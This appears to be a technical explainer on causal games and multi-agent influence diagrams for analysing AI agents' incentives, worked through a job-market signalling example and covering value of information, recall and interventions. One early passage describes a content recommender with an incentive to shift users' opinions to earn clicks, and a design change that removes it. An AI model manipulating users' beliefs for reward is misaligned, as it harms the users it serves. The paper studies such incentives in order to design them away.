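# Why causal games suit the analysis of AI agents' incentives, and what they give up to graphical and action-graph games

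## Game representations and the questions an incentive analysis asks

A causal game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers whose choices affect one another. It is a graph whose nodes are variables, such as a job applicant's education or a firm's profit, and whose arrows show which variables cause which. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model to join game theory, which studies how rational agents act when the outcome depends on what others do, with causal modelling, which predicts the effects of intervening in a system. The paper lists the analysis of incentives, including those of AI systems, among the model's applications.

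Modellers can also represent a game as a graphical game, with one node per player, or as an action-graph game, with one node per action. Researchers developed these formats mostly to store games with many players compactly and solve them quickly. A format that does this well may still be poor for studying incentives, and vice versa.

### What a designer wants to know

Suppose a company is about to deploy an AI system among people and other systems that will respond to it. The designer would like to know what information would help the system, what it will react to, what it will try to influence, and how a different design would change the answers.

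A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. There is a response incentive on a variable if an optimal agent's decisions vary with it. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent can use its decision to change that variable and, through it, its own payoff. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this incentive is "instrumental" because controlling the variable is a means to utility, not a side effect of pursuing something else.

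These distinctions matter when designing a content recommender. In an example from *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts can shift the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. If the designer rewards predicted clicks instead, changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it keeps showing posts the user wants.

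That argument depends on which variables exist, what the agent can affect, and which paths lead from its decision to its reward, not on exact payoffs. A representation suited to incentive analysis has to show those facts explicitly.

### The job-market game

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their framework with a hiring problem. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and knows which. The worker chooses whether to go to university and then applies to a firm that uses an automated hiring system. The system sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and either offers them the job or rejects them.

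A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, and −1 for rejecting a hard one, which is a missed opportunity. Hammond and colleagues do not specify the probability that a worker is hard-working, so the calculations below use one half.

| Temperament | University | Outcome | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
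|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | Job | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | Yes | Rejection | −1 | −1 |
| Hard-working | No | Job | 5 | 3 |
| Hard-working | No | Rejection | 0 | −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | Job | 3 | −2 |
| Lazy | Yes | Rejection | −2 | 0 |
| Lazy | No | Job | 5 | −2 |
| Lazy | No | Rejection | 0 | 0 |

University teaches nothing of value to the firm in this game. Its only possible use to the firm is as a signal of temperament.

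### Expected utility and Nash equilibrium

Each side needs a policy, a plan for every situation it might observe. The worker's policy gives the chance of attending university for each temperament, and the hiring system's policy gives the chance of an offer for each level of education. An agent's expected utility is its probability-weighted average payoff under a full set of policies. If everyone attends and the system hires only graduates, the worker's expected utility is ½ · 4 + ½ · 3 = 3.5 and the firm's is ½ · 3 + ½ · (−2) = 0.5.

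A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy. The policies just described form one. A hard-working applicant who skipped university would get a payoff of 0 instead of 4, and a lazy one would get 0 instead of 3. If the system rejected graduates, the firm's average payoff would fall from 0.5 to −0.5. Its harsh rule for non-graduates doesn't lower the firm's payoff, because there are no non-graduates.

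In another equilibrium, nobody attends and the system hires everyone. The worker then averages 5, and the firm again averages 0.5. Let q be the probability the system assigns to an applicant being hard-working. Hiring yields 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2 on average and rejecting yields −q, so hiring is better whenever q is above one third, and without a signal q is one half.

Agents may also randomise. Suppose hard-working people attend university half the time and lazy people never do, while the system hires all graduates and 80% of non-graduates. A hard-working applicant gets 4 either way (5 − 1 with university, 0.8 · 5 without). A lazy one gets 4 by not attending and only 3 by attending. One third of the non-graduates are hard-working, which makes the system indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. So this is also an equilibrium. Perfect sorting, where only hard-working people attend and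 the system hires only graduates, is not an equilibrium, because a lazy applicant would get 5 − 2 = 3 by attending and 0 by not attending.

John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but a game can have several, as this one does. A prediction of what the hiring system will do is therefore incomplete until the modeller says which equilibrium is meant. Hammond and colleagues handle this by asking questions about sets of equilibria, such as whether a change would help an agent in every equilibrium.

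### Payoff tables and game trees

The oldest way to write down a game is the normal form, a table that lists each player's payoff for every combination of actions. With n players and m actions each, there are mⁿ combinations, so the table holds n · mⁿ numbers. If each player has three actions, the table holds 18 numbers for two players, 590,490 for ten, and about 70 billion for twenty.

The table also assumes that everyone moves at once. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a review for practitioners, recommend tables for problems like simultaneous pricing and game trees for problems like negotiation, where the order of moves matters. A sequential game can be put into a table by treating each whole policy as a single action. In the job market, the worker has four policies without randomisation (one of two choices for each of two temperaments)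 and so does the hiring system, so the table has 16 cells and 32 numbers. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, in *Action-Graph Games*, regard this conversion as mainly of theoretical interest because it tends to make the game far larger.

A game tree, or extensive form, lists every possible history. The tree for the job market starts with a chance move that picks the worker's temperament. It then branches on the worker's choice at two nodes and on the hiring decision at four, and ends in eight leaves, each with a payoff for the worker and one for the firm. Because the system cannot see temperament, the tree also needs information sets, which group nodes that the decision-maker cannot tell apart. There are two here, one for the two nodes that follow university and one for the two that follow no university.

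Trees handle order and information, but they also grow quickly. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) gives the example of a road under construction through empty land. Each of n landowners has some private information about their plot, sees what the neighbours immediately to the north have built, and chooses what to build. If each piece of private information and choice has three possible values, the tree has 3²ⁿ leaves. That is 6,561 leaves for four landowners and roughly 2.8 × 10³² for 34. Yet the situation is simple to describe, because each landowner's payoff depends only on their own plot and the ones next to it.

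Apart from their size, tables and trees are hard to use for incentive analysis because they "obscure much of the structure of real-world games", as Koller and Milch (2003) complain in the journal version of their paper. In the job market example, the firm does not care about education as such, but a reader of the tree can learn this only by comparing the firm's payoffs leaf by leaf. The tree also splits the hiring decision into four nodes in two groups. The designer's questions are about variables such as temperament or education, but the tree is organized by histories instead.

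### Bayesian networks and d-separation

The remedy came from Bayesian networks, a tool for probability. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a random variable with a probability distribution that depends only on the node's parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying these local distributions gives the probability of any complete outcome.

Once the policies in the job market are fixed, three of its variables form such a network: temperament → education → offer. Their joint probability is P(temperament) · P(education | temperament) · P(offer | education). In the equilibrium with randomisation, the probability that an applicant is hard-working, goes to university and gets an offer is ½ · ½ · 1 = ¼.

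Temperament and offer are correlated in this network. A hard-working applicant gets an offer with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.9, and a lazy one with probability 0.8. Among applicants without a degree, however, the probability is 0.8 for both groups. Temperament affects the offer only through education, so once we know an applicant's education, knowing their temperament doesn't help us predict the offer.

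The general test for such independence is d-separation, which needs only the graph. It checks whether every path between two variables is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), where B is a common cause. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless we condition on B or on something downstream of B.

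Colliders are less intuitive. Learning the value of a common effect can make its causes dependent, even if they were independent before. Suppose the hiring system in the job market example tosses a coin, so that temperament and offer are independent, and both affect the firm's payoff. If we learn that the payoff was negative, the firm either hired a lazy worker or rejected a hard-working one. If we then learn that the applicant got the job, we can conclude that the applicant is lazy.

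A graph without numbers can rule out a dependence between two variables, but it cannot establish that one exists. If a set of other variables blocks every path between the two, they are independent given that set in every distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given that set in at least one such distribution, but perhaps not in the one being studied.

### From influence diagrams to MAIDs

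An influence diagram adds two kinds of node to a Bayesian network: decisions, which have no probability distribution until someone chooses one, and utilities, which hold the decision-maker's payoffs. Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed the format for a single decision-maker. Koller and Milch extended it to several with the multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. A MAID consists of:

- a set of agents;
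- a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are chance variables, decision variables and utility variables, with each decision and each utility assigned to one agent;
- for each chance variable, a probability distribution over its values for every combination of its parents' values;
- for each utility variable, a function that turns its parents' values into a number. Utility variables have no outgoing arrows.

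The parents of a decision are the variables whose values the agent knows when choosing. A decision rule gives a probability for each action under each combination of those values, and an agent's policy is the full set of its decision rules. (Koller and Milch say "strategy" where later authors say "policy".) A decision rule has the same form as the distribution of a chance variable, so once every agent has a policy, the decisions behave like chance variables and the MAID becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. An agent's expected utility is the sum of the expected values of its utility variables in that network, and a Nash equilibrium is defined as before.

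The MAID for the job market has five nodes: temperament, the worker's education decision, the system's hiring decision, the worker's utility and the firm's utility. Seven arrows connect them. Temperament points to the education decision, because the worker knows their own temperament, and to both utilities. The education decision points to the hiring decision, because the system sees it, and to the worker's utility, because university is costly. The hiring decision points to both utilities.

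The missing arrows are also informative. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, point to two in nearly the same game. The absence of an arrow from temperament to the hiring decision replaces the information sets of the game tree. The absence of an arrow from education to the firm's utility shows that the firm does not care about degrees for their own sake. By d-separation, the worker's payoff and the firm's payoff are also independent given temperament and the hiring decision, since those two variables block every path between them.

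The MAID needs slightly fewer numbers than the other representations in this small example. It takes 13 (one probability for temperament, eight values for the worker's utility and four for the firm's), compared with 17 for the tree and 32 for the table of policies. The difference is enormous in Koller and Milch's road example, because each landowner adds one chance variable and one decision with at most three parents, so the MAID grows only in proportion to the number of landowners, n.

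MAIDs are not always smaller than game trees. Koller and Milch warn that a naive MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree when the available moves depend heavily on what happened earlier. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, add that a careful construction yields a MAID no larger than the tree, though they describe the details as fairly technical. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that ordinary MAIDs also cannot in general represent agents who hold different beliefs about which game they are playing.

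A MAID gives an incentive analysis a graph that a modeller can draw before knowing the payoffs. This matters in practice because computing an equilibrium in any of these formats requires the payoffs, which Vonk and colleagues call demanding to find out.

### What an edge means

The choice between the formats depends on what an edge means in each. In a MAID, an arrow into a chance or utility variable means that its value depends on the variable at the arrow's tail, while an arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) defines graphical games, in which an edge between two players means that one player's action can affect the other's payoff. In an action-graph game, an arrow from action A to action B means that the payoff for choosing B depends on how many players choose A.

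As a graphical game, the job market has two nodes, worker and firm, joined by one edge. Graphical games describe simultaneous moves, so each side picks a whole policy at once, and the payoffs form the same 16-cell table as before. The basic action graph has eight nodes, one for each policy of each side. (Jiang and colleagues have extended action-graph games to dynamic games and to games with private information.) Both the graphical game and the basic action graph give the correct equilibria, but neither has a node for temperament, which is only averaged into the payoffs.

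Suppose the designer asks what the hiring system would gain from a personality test that reveals temperament. In the MAID, the modeller adds one arrow, from temperament to the hiring decision, and solves the game again. The two-node graph stays the same, but its table changes because the system now has four situations to plan for and therefore 16 policies. The modeller has to return to the original story to fill in 64 cells.

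Action-graph games suit other questions better. Jiang and colleagues describe vendors along a beach who care only about how many others are selling ice cream or strawberries nearby. An action graph represents this dependence directly and stays the same however many vendors there are, whereas a MAID needs a separate decision node for each vendor.

A MAID is not by itself a causal model. Hammond and colleagues note that paths between its non-decision variables need not represent causal relationships, so an arrow from one chance variable to another may represent only a correlation. A causal game requires those arrows to represent causation. Without that requirement, a modeller cannot use the graph to predict what happens when someone changes a variable from outside.

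## What an agent knows: information edges and the value of information

In a MAID, the arrows into a decision show what the agent knows, and so determine how many decision rules it can choose from. Each extra yes-or-no observation squares the number of deterministic rules. The hiring system sees only education, so it has 2² = 4. Without the arrow from education it would have two, hiring everyone or rejecting everyone, and with a second arrow, from temperament, it would have 2⁴ = 16.

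A game tree represents the same knowledge with information sets. Hammond and colleagues define a strategy as giving one set of probabilities over actions for each information set, so the hiring system has to treat hard-working and lazy graduates alike. If the modeller adds a fact that the system can't see, such as whether the applicant lives nearby, the MAID needs only one new node, with no arrow to the hiring decision. The number of hiring nodes in the tree doubles from four to eight, and the modeller has to sort all eight into the right information sets.

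Basic graphical games and action-graph games cannot represent this information because every player moves once, without observing anything first. They can represent the job market only as the 16-cell table of whole policies. Here is that table, with the worker's average payoff first and the firm's second.

| Who attends university | Hire everyone | Hire graduates only | Hire non-graduates only | Hire nobody |
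|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| Only the hard-working | 4.5, 0.5 | 2, 1.5 | 2, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Only the lazy | 4, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, −0.5 |
| Nobody | 5, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 | 5, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 |

Temperament no longer appears in the numbers. When only hard-working people attend and the firm hires only graduates, the firm's payoff of 1.5 is the average of 3 and 0, but neither figure is in the table. The same 32 numbers would fit a game in which two people with no private information each pick one of four options, so only the row and column labels show who knows what.

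Action-graph games that have been extended to handle private information can represent observations. *Temporal Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer, 2012) showed that one can read such a game as a MAID with many extra chance nodes, whose parents fully determine their values.

### The value of seeing a variable

To find the value of information of a variable X for a decision D, compare the best the agent can do with and without an arrow from X to D:

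value of information = (highest expected utility with X → D) − (highest expected utility without X → D)

The agent picks a new best policy in each case. With a single agent, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. X must not be downstream of D, since the new arrow from X to D would then create a cycle.

In a game with several agents, giving one agent more information can do harm, because the others may change their policies once they learn of it. We can set this aside for now by fixing the worker's policy at "never university". The worker's choice then behaves like a chance variable, and the only decision left is the hiring system's.

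Without seeing temperament, the system does best by hiring everyone, which earns the firm 0.5 on average, as before. If it sees temperament, it hires the hard-working and rejects the lazy, and the firm earns ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 1.5 on average, so the value of information is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

The value of seeing temperament depends on how common hard work is. If a share p of applicants are hard-working, the firm earns an average of 3p per applicant when the system sees temperament. Otherwise it earns the larger of 5p − 2 (hire everyone) and −p (reject everyone). The value of the information is therefore the smaller of 2(1 − p) and 4p. If the system would otherwise hire everyone, the firm saves 2 on each lazy applicant. If it would otherwise reject everyone, the firm gains 4 on each hard-working applicant, because it gets 3 instead of −1. The value peaks at 4/3 when p is one third, where hiring everyone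 and rejecting everyone would earn the firm the same amount. It falls to zero when applicants are all hard-working or all lazy.

The value of an observation also depends on the worker's policy. Suppose p is again one half, and all hard-working people and no others attend university. Education then reveals temperament completely, so seeing education is worth 1 and seeing temperament as well adds nothing.

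Suppose the worker uses the policy from the equilibrium with randomisation, in which half of the hard-working people attend and none of the lazy people do. Education is still informative, but seeing it has zero value, because an observation is valuable only if it can lead the agent to a better choice. The system does best to hire graduates and is indifferent about non-graduates, so it can do no better than hire everyone, which it would have done without seeing their education.

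### A test on the graph alone

For diagrams with a single decision, *Agent Incentives* gives an exact test that needs no numbers. Add the arrow X → D if it is missing. Let U_D be the agent's utility variables downstream of D, and let Pa_D be the parents of D, which are its observations. Then X is a nonrequisite observation if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations together block every path from X to the utilities that the decision can affect. Otherwise, X is requisite. A graph admits value of information for X if X has positive value for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs that fits the graph. *Agent Incentives* states that this is true if and only if X is requisite.

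In the job market with the worker's policy fixed, temperament passes the test because it has a direct arrow to the firm's utility. Education also passes, through the open path education ← temperament → firm's utility. The test can't detect that education has no value under some of the worker's policies, because that depends on numerical values as well as the graph.

*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and that determines their grades. Gender influences none of these, so high school can have value for the predictor but gender cannot. Race also has no value as long as high school is an input, because high school blocks the path from race to grades. If the university removes high school from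 the inputs, the path opens and race can become valuable. The predictor might then gain from any input that correlates with race.

The "only if" half of the theorem, called soundness, means that when the test rules out value, X has no value under any numbers that fit the graph. This follows from d-separation, since an observation that carries no further information about the relevant payoffs cannot improve the choice. The "if" half, called completeness, means that whenever the test doesn't rule out value, some numbers that fit the graph make X valuable. So no sound test that uses the graph alone can rule out value in more cases.

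Completeness is harder to prove. An open path guarantees that X and the utility are dependent for some parameter values, but as the case of the half-attending workers showed, dependence is not enough for value. *Agent Incentives* points out that Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt at a proof overlooked this. For any graph that passes the test, the proof has to construct a problem in which the agent needs X.

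For simple paths, a coin toss is enough to show that information can have value. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent earns 1 for calling a coin correctly and 0 otherwise. The agent earns 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

When a path contains a collider, showing that an observation has value takes an example that works more like a cipher. In one such example, a key and a message are set by two fair coin flips, and the agent sees a third variable that records only whether they match. The agent earns 1 for naming the message. If it sees only the match variable or only the key, it can do no better than guess, and it averages 0.5. With both, it can work out the message and earn 1. The key is therefore worth 0.5 to an agent that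 already sees the match variable, even though the key and the message are independent. A designer who checked inputs one at a time for correlation with the payoff would miss this.

### Observations an agent can ignore

Suppose the firm buys a personality test that reveals temperament, so that both temperament and education have arrows into the hiring decision. Education then no longer meets the graphical criterion for value of information. Temperament blocks the path through the fork, and the hiring decision blocks the path education → hiring → firm's utility. The system can choose optimally without observing education, so the modeller can delete the arrow from education to the hiring decision.

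*Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) calls such observations ignorable. The decision has an optimal rule that does not use them, whatever the game's probabilities and payoffs and whatever policies the agents follow. Deleting one ignorable arrow can make another ignorable, so the modeller repeats the test until no ignorable arrows remain. The resulting graph is called the minimal reduction. In problems with one agent and adequate memory, the order of deletion does not affect the result.

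For games with several agents, Milch and Koller call a reduction safe if every Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. They prove that repeatedly deleting arrows is safe when agents remember enough, but the procedure can leave more arrows than necessary. In one of their examples, a movie star tries to avoid a robot that wants to eat at the same restaurant as the star, and both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign. Neither cares about signs, but the procedure deletes nothing because neither can safely ignore the sign while the other might be acting on it.

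Their remedy is to delete all the information arrows and then put back those an agent would use. In the restaurant example, they put none back. Removing arrows can greatly reduce the number of situations an agent has to plan for. Milch and Koller extend the road-building game so that each landowner sees everything built further north on both sides of the road. A landowner in the fifth row then has 3⁹ = 19,683 situations to plan for. In the reduced graph, each landowner needs to know only the two nearest buildings to the north and their own private information, which makes 27 situations.

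But a safe reduction can lose equilibria. With the personality test in place, one equilibrium of the job market has hard-working people attend university while the system hires only hard-working graduates. A hard-working applicant who skipped university would lose the job, and refusing to hire such applicants doesn't hurt the firm, because there are none in this equilibrium. Once the modeller deletes the arrow from education, the system can no longer follow this rule and the equilibrium disappears.

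Sometimes the lost equilibrium is the one everyone prefers. In another of Milch and Koller's examples, the robot knows which restaurant has better food but only wants to eat with the star. The star wants good food and can see where the robot goes. Both do as well as possible if the robot picks the better restaurant and the star follows. Yet the robot's knowledge is ignorable, since the star would follow the robot anywhere, and deleting the arrow that represents this knowledge leaves the star to guess which restaurant is better. An agent can do without an ignorable observation, given what the others do, but a designer can't conclude that the agent won't use it.

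The reduced graph has a further use in single-agent problems, because the graphical test for response incentives starts from it.

### Several decisions and the need for memory

Many AI systems make a series of decisions, so a model of them must specify what they remember. In a MAID, an agent remembers an earlier observation or action only if an arrow leads from it to the later decision. An agent has perfect recall if its decisions can be ordered so that each has arrows from every earlier decision and from everything the agent observed when making those decisions. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that perfect recall in a game tree means that every information set reflects the agent's own past information sets and actions.

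Sufficient recall is a weaker condition that holds if one can order the agent's decisions so that the best rule at each does not depend on which rules the agent followed earlier. A hiring system that handles unrelated applicants can meet this condition without keeping information about earlier ones. Hammond and colleagues note that if every agent in a MAID has sufficient recall, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision.

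The completeness result is also limited to diagrams with sufficient recall, or "soluble" diagrams. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that in such diagrams, with one agent making several decisions, a chance variable X can have positive value for a decision D if and only if the arrow X → D remains in the minimal reduction.

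The coin-toss construction no longer works by itself here. Suppose an agent sees a coin, makes a first choice, sees the coin again, makes a second choice, and earns 1 if the second choice matches the coin. It can ignore the coin the first time and still earn 1. The proof therefore adds a second puzzle, which the agent can solve only if its later decision passes on what it did in the earlier one.

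van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to an AI system that acts in several rounds and receives a suggested action from a human each time. Treating the human's policy as fixed, they find that the suggestions can have positive value, because they can carry information about the reward. This gives a formal basis to an earlier claim that such a system can learn what is rewarding from the orders it receives.

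The theorem leaves out the value of remembering one's own past decisions. An agent that always takes the same first action doesn't need to observe that action, even where the graphical test leaves the arrow in place. But without sufficient recall, such memories can matter. Carey and colleagues describe a case in which the first decision follows a coin flip, and at the second decision the agent can learn the result only by seeing the first. Remembering is then worth 0.5, because the first action conveys the result. For graphs of this kind, Lee and Bareinboim proposed a more powerful test in 2020. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, but left open whether the whole test is complete.

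### Copies and systems without memory

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) observes that most formal models of decision-making in AI assume perfect recall. It adds that forgetting is easier to model in AI agents than in people, because it is clear what an AI agent will and will not remember.

Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish forgetful agents, which cannot recall what they saw or chose earlier, from absent-minded agents, which cannot recall whether they have already made a decision. An absent-minded agent therefore has to use the same rule each time.

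Their example of absent-mindedness is a well-known puzzle about a driver who passes two identical-looking motorway exits. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never does gets 1. If the driver exits with probability p each time, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p², which peaks at 4/3 when p = 1/3. A driver who could tell the exits apart would get 4, so that knowledge is worth 4 − 4/3 = 8/3.

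The same reasoning applies to copies of an AI system. Suppose a company runs two copies of a customer-service agent and earns 1 if exactly one of them answers a complaint. If both follow the same rule and cannot communicate, the company earns nothing from a rule without randomisation, because both copies answer or neither does. If each copy answers independently with probability p, the company earns 2p(1 − p) on average, which is at most one half. If the second copy could see whether the first had answered, the company would earn 1, so the extra arrow is worth one half. But if the company can give the copies different rules, it can have one always answer and the other never answer. It then earns 1 without the arrow, so the arrow is worth nothing.

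The ordinary MAID graph does not distinguish these two cases. Fox and colleagues show the difference by adding a node for each decision rule, with arrows to the decisions it governs. An absent-minded agent has one such node with arrows to several decisions. They count agents with memoryless policies as absent-minded, since these agents apply one rule at every time step. They also extend the analysis to teams whose members cannot fully communicate.

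Forgetting can also leave a game without the usual kind of equilibrium. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, Bob submits his move in advance and has to confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers it. He loses if his two choices disagree. If he always plays the same side, Alice can exploit this, and if he randomises separately each time, he often contradicts himself. Fox and colleagues prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium in which Bob randomises separately at each decision. One exists if he can toss a coin once at the start to choose a plan for both decisions. Before analysing the incentives of a system without memory, a modeller therefore has to establish whether it can carry a random choice from one decision to the next.

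### Why correlation is enough

The value of information depends on how well an observation predicts the payoffs of the available choices, not on why it predicts them. Suppose the personality test is right 80% of the time for both temperaments, and nobody attends university. The system hires applicants who score well, for an average payoff of 2, and rejects the others, for an average of −0.2. The firm earns an average of 0.9 across all applicants, which is 0.4 more than it would earn without the score. This difference is the same whether the modeller draws the arrow from temperament to score or from score to temperament, as long as the joint probabilities are the same.

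*Agent Incentives* notes that its results on value of information do not require a causal diagram. The model must still correctly predict what follows from each choice the agent could make, but the arrows among the other variables need only get the conditional independences right. Value of information is therefore a reason to choose a MAID over a format without observations, but not to choose a causal game over an ordinary MAID. The direction of the arrow matters when the firm wants to know whether coaching applicants to score higher will make them work harder.

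## Causal arrows and interventions on chance variables

Correlations alone cannot show whether coaching would make applicants work harder, because that is a question about the effect of a change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three levels, each needing stronger assumptions than the one before. The first is association, or what we can infer about one variable from the value of another. The second is intervention, or what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. The third is counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what we know did happen.

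Hammond and colleagues ask questions of all three kinds about the job market, and the answers differ even within a single equilibrium. In the equilibrium with randomisation, half of the hard-working people and none of the lazy ones attend university, while the system hires all graduates and 80% of non-graduates.

- Given that a worker went to university, what is their expected payoff? Only hard-working people attend, so it is 4.
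- What is a worker's expected payoff if someone forces them to attend and the hiring policy stays the same? Being forced reveals nothing about temperament, so it is ½ · 4 + ½ · 3 = 3.5.
- Given that a worker did not attend, what would their expected payoff have been if they had? One third of non-graduates are hard-working, so it is ⅓ · 4 + ⅔ · 3, or about 3.33. (Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 here, which is the result if one leaves the probability of hard work at one half.)

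### The do-operator

Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x. In the graph, the modeller deletes every arrow into X, fixes its value, and leaves the conditional distributions of all other variables as they were. For outcomes in which X = x, the new joint probability is

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ) over every variable Vᵢ except X

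All other outcomes have probability zero. The factor for X drops out because X no longer depends on its parents. Conditioning on X = x keeps that factor, so learning the value of X also changes what we believe about its causes. A worker who chose university can therefore expect 4, while one who was forced to go can expect only 3.5.

A soft intervention gives X a new probability distribution instead of a fixed value, for example when a lottery allocates university places. The new distribution may depend on different variables than the old one did, as long as this creates no cycle in the graph.

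These calculations are correct only if the arrows are causal. In a causal Bayesian network, the product formula gives the right distribution for every intervention on any set of variables. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) likewise explain the direction of an arrow by saying that an outside intervention on a variable affects its descendants but not its ancestors.

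### Two diagrams with the same best policy

Suppose the hiring system sees a record S instead of education. The record is good if the applicant completed a training course and bad otherwise. Half of all applicants are diligent, and the record matches diligence, T, with probability 0.8. (Diligence replaces temperament because a course might change an applicant's diligence.) The firm's payoffs are the same as before, and the system does best to hire applicants with a good record.

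| Record | Applicant | Probability | Decision | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Diligent | 0.4 | Hire | 3 |
| Good | Lazy | 0.1 | Hire | −2 |
| Bad | Diligent | 0.1 | Reject | −1 |
| Bad | Lazy | 0.4 | Reject | 0 |

The firm earns an average of 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.9 per applicant, as it did with the personality test.

Two causal explanations fit these numbers. The course may teach nothing, but diligent people are more likely to finish it (T → S), or the course may make people diligent (S → T). In the first diagram, the probability of a diligent applicant with a good record is P(T) · P(S | T) = 0.5 · 0.8. In the second, it is P(S) · P(T | S), which is also 0.5 · 0.8. The two diagrams also give the same probabilities for the other three rows.

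Now suppose every applicant completes the course and the hiring policy stays fixed. Every record is good, so the system hires everyone. If T → S, half of the new employees are diligent, and the firm earns ½ · 3 − ½ · 2 = 0.5 on average. If S → T, 80% of them are diligent, and the firm earns 0.8 · 3 − 0.2 · 2 = 2.0.

| Change, with the hiring policy fixed | Firm's average payoff if T → S | Firm's average payoff if S → T |
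|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Every applicant completes the course | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A lottery picks half of the applicants to complete it | 0 | 0.9 |

Sending everyone on the course therefore lowers the firm's payoff by 0.4 per applicant if T → S and raises it by 1.1 if S → T, before any fees. The loss of 0.4 is exactly the value of the information in the record, which disappears when every record is good. The lottery makes the record pure noise if T → S. It changes nothing if S → T, because half of the applicants were already completing the course and it works just as well on those the lottery picks.

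As with the personality test, we cannot distinguish the two diagrams by solving the game. Heckerman says in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* that one advantage of reasoning about causes locally is that a decision-maker may not need to know whether a particular dependency is causal. The hiring system does not need to know this, but a designer who wants to predict the effect of changing the course does.

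Collecting more records of the same kind would not help either, because both diagrams predict the same data. Assigning people to the course by lottery would show which diagram is right. If S → T, 80% of those picked for the course and 20% of the others would turn out diligent. If T → S, half of each group would.

### What a causal game adds to a MAID

Hammond and colleagues place ordinary MAIDs between the first and second of Pearl's levels. Decisions in a MAID already work as interventions, because the agent sets them from outside the network of probabilities. A modeller can therefore use either diagram to predict what the firm would earn if the system hired everyone regardless of their record, and both give the correct answer of 0.5. But the arrow between S and T need not point from cause to effect, so the modeller can't rely on either diagram to predict the effect of do(S = good).

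A causal game is a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever policies the agents follow. It has the same nodes, arrows and numbers as any other MAID, but it also assumes that each chance or utility variable keeps the same distribution, given its parents, when someone sets other variables from outside. A modeller who draws S → T in a causal game claims that 80% of people would be diligent after the course even if the firm had pushed them into it. That claim has to be based on an experiment or on knowledge of how the course works.

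Arrows into decisions also have a causal meaning once the policies are fixed. A change to the record changes the hiring decision, and the intervention on S affects the firm's payoff through that decision when the arrow runs T → S. If the system could revise its policy after learning of the intervention, a further calculation would be needed.

The idea of giving influence diagrams a causal meaning is older than causal games. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, showed that ordinary influence diagrams can mislead in two ways. First, a diagram can lack an arrow from a decision to something it affects. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin toss and the diagram leaves out the toss. The chance of winning is one half whichever side they pick, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though on any given toss their choice decides whether they win.

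Second, a diagram can have an arrow where there is no effect. In another of their examples, a gene influences both lung cancer and cardiovascular health. If the modeller leaves out the gene, the diagram needs extra arrows into cardiovascular health to account for the correlation. One of these comes from smoking, which has no effect on cardiovascular health in the example.

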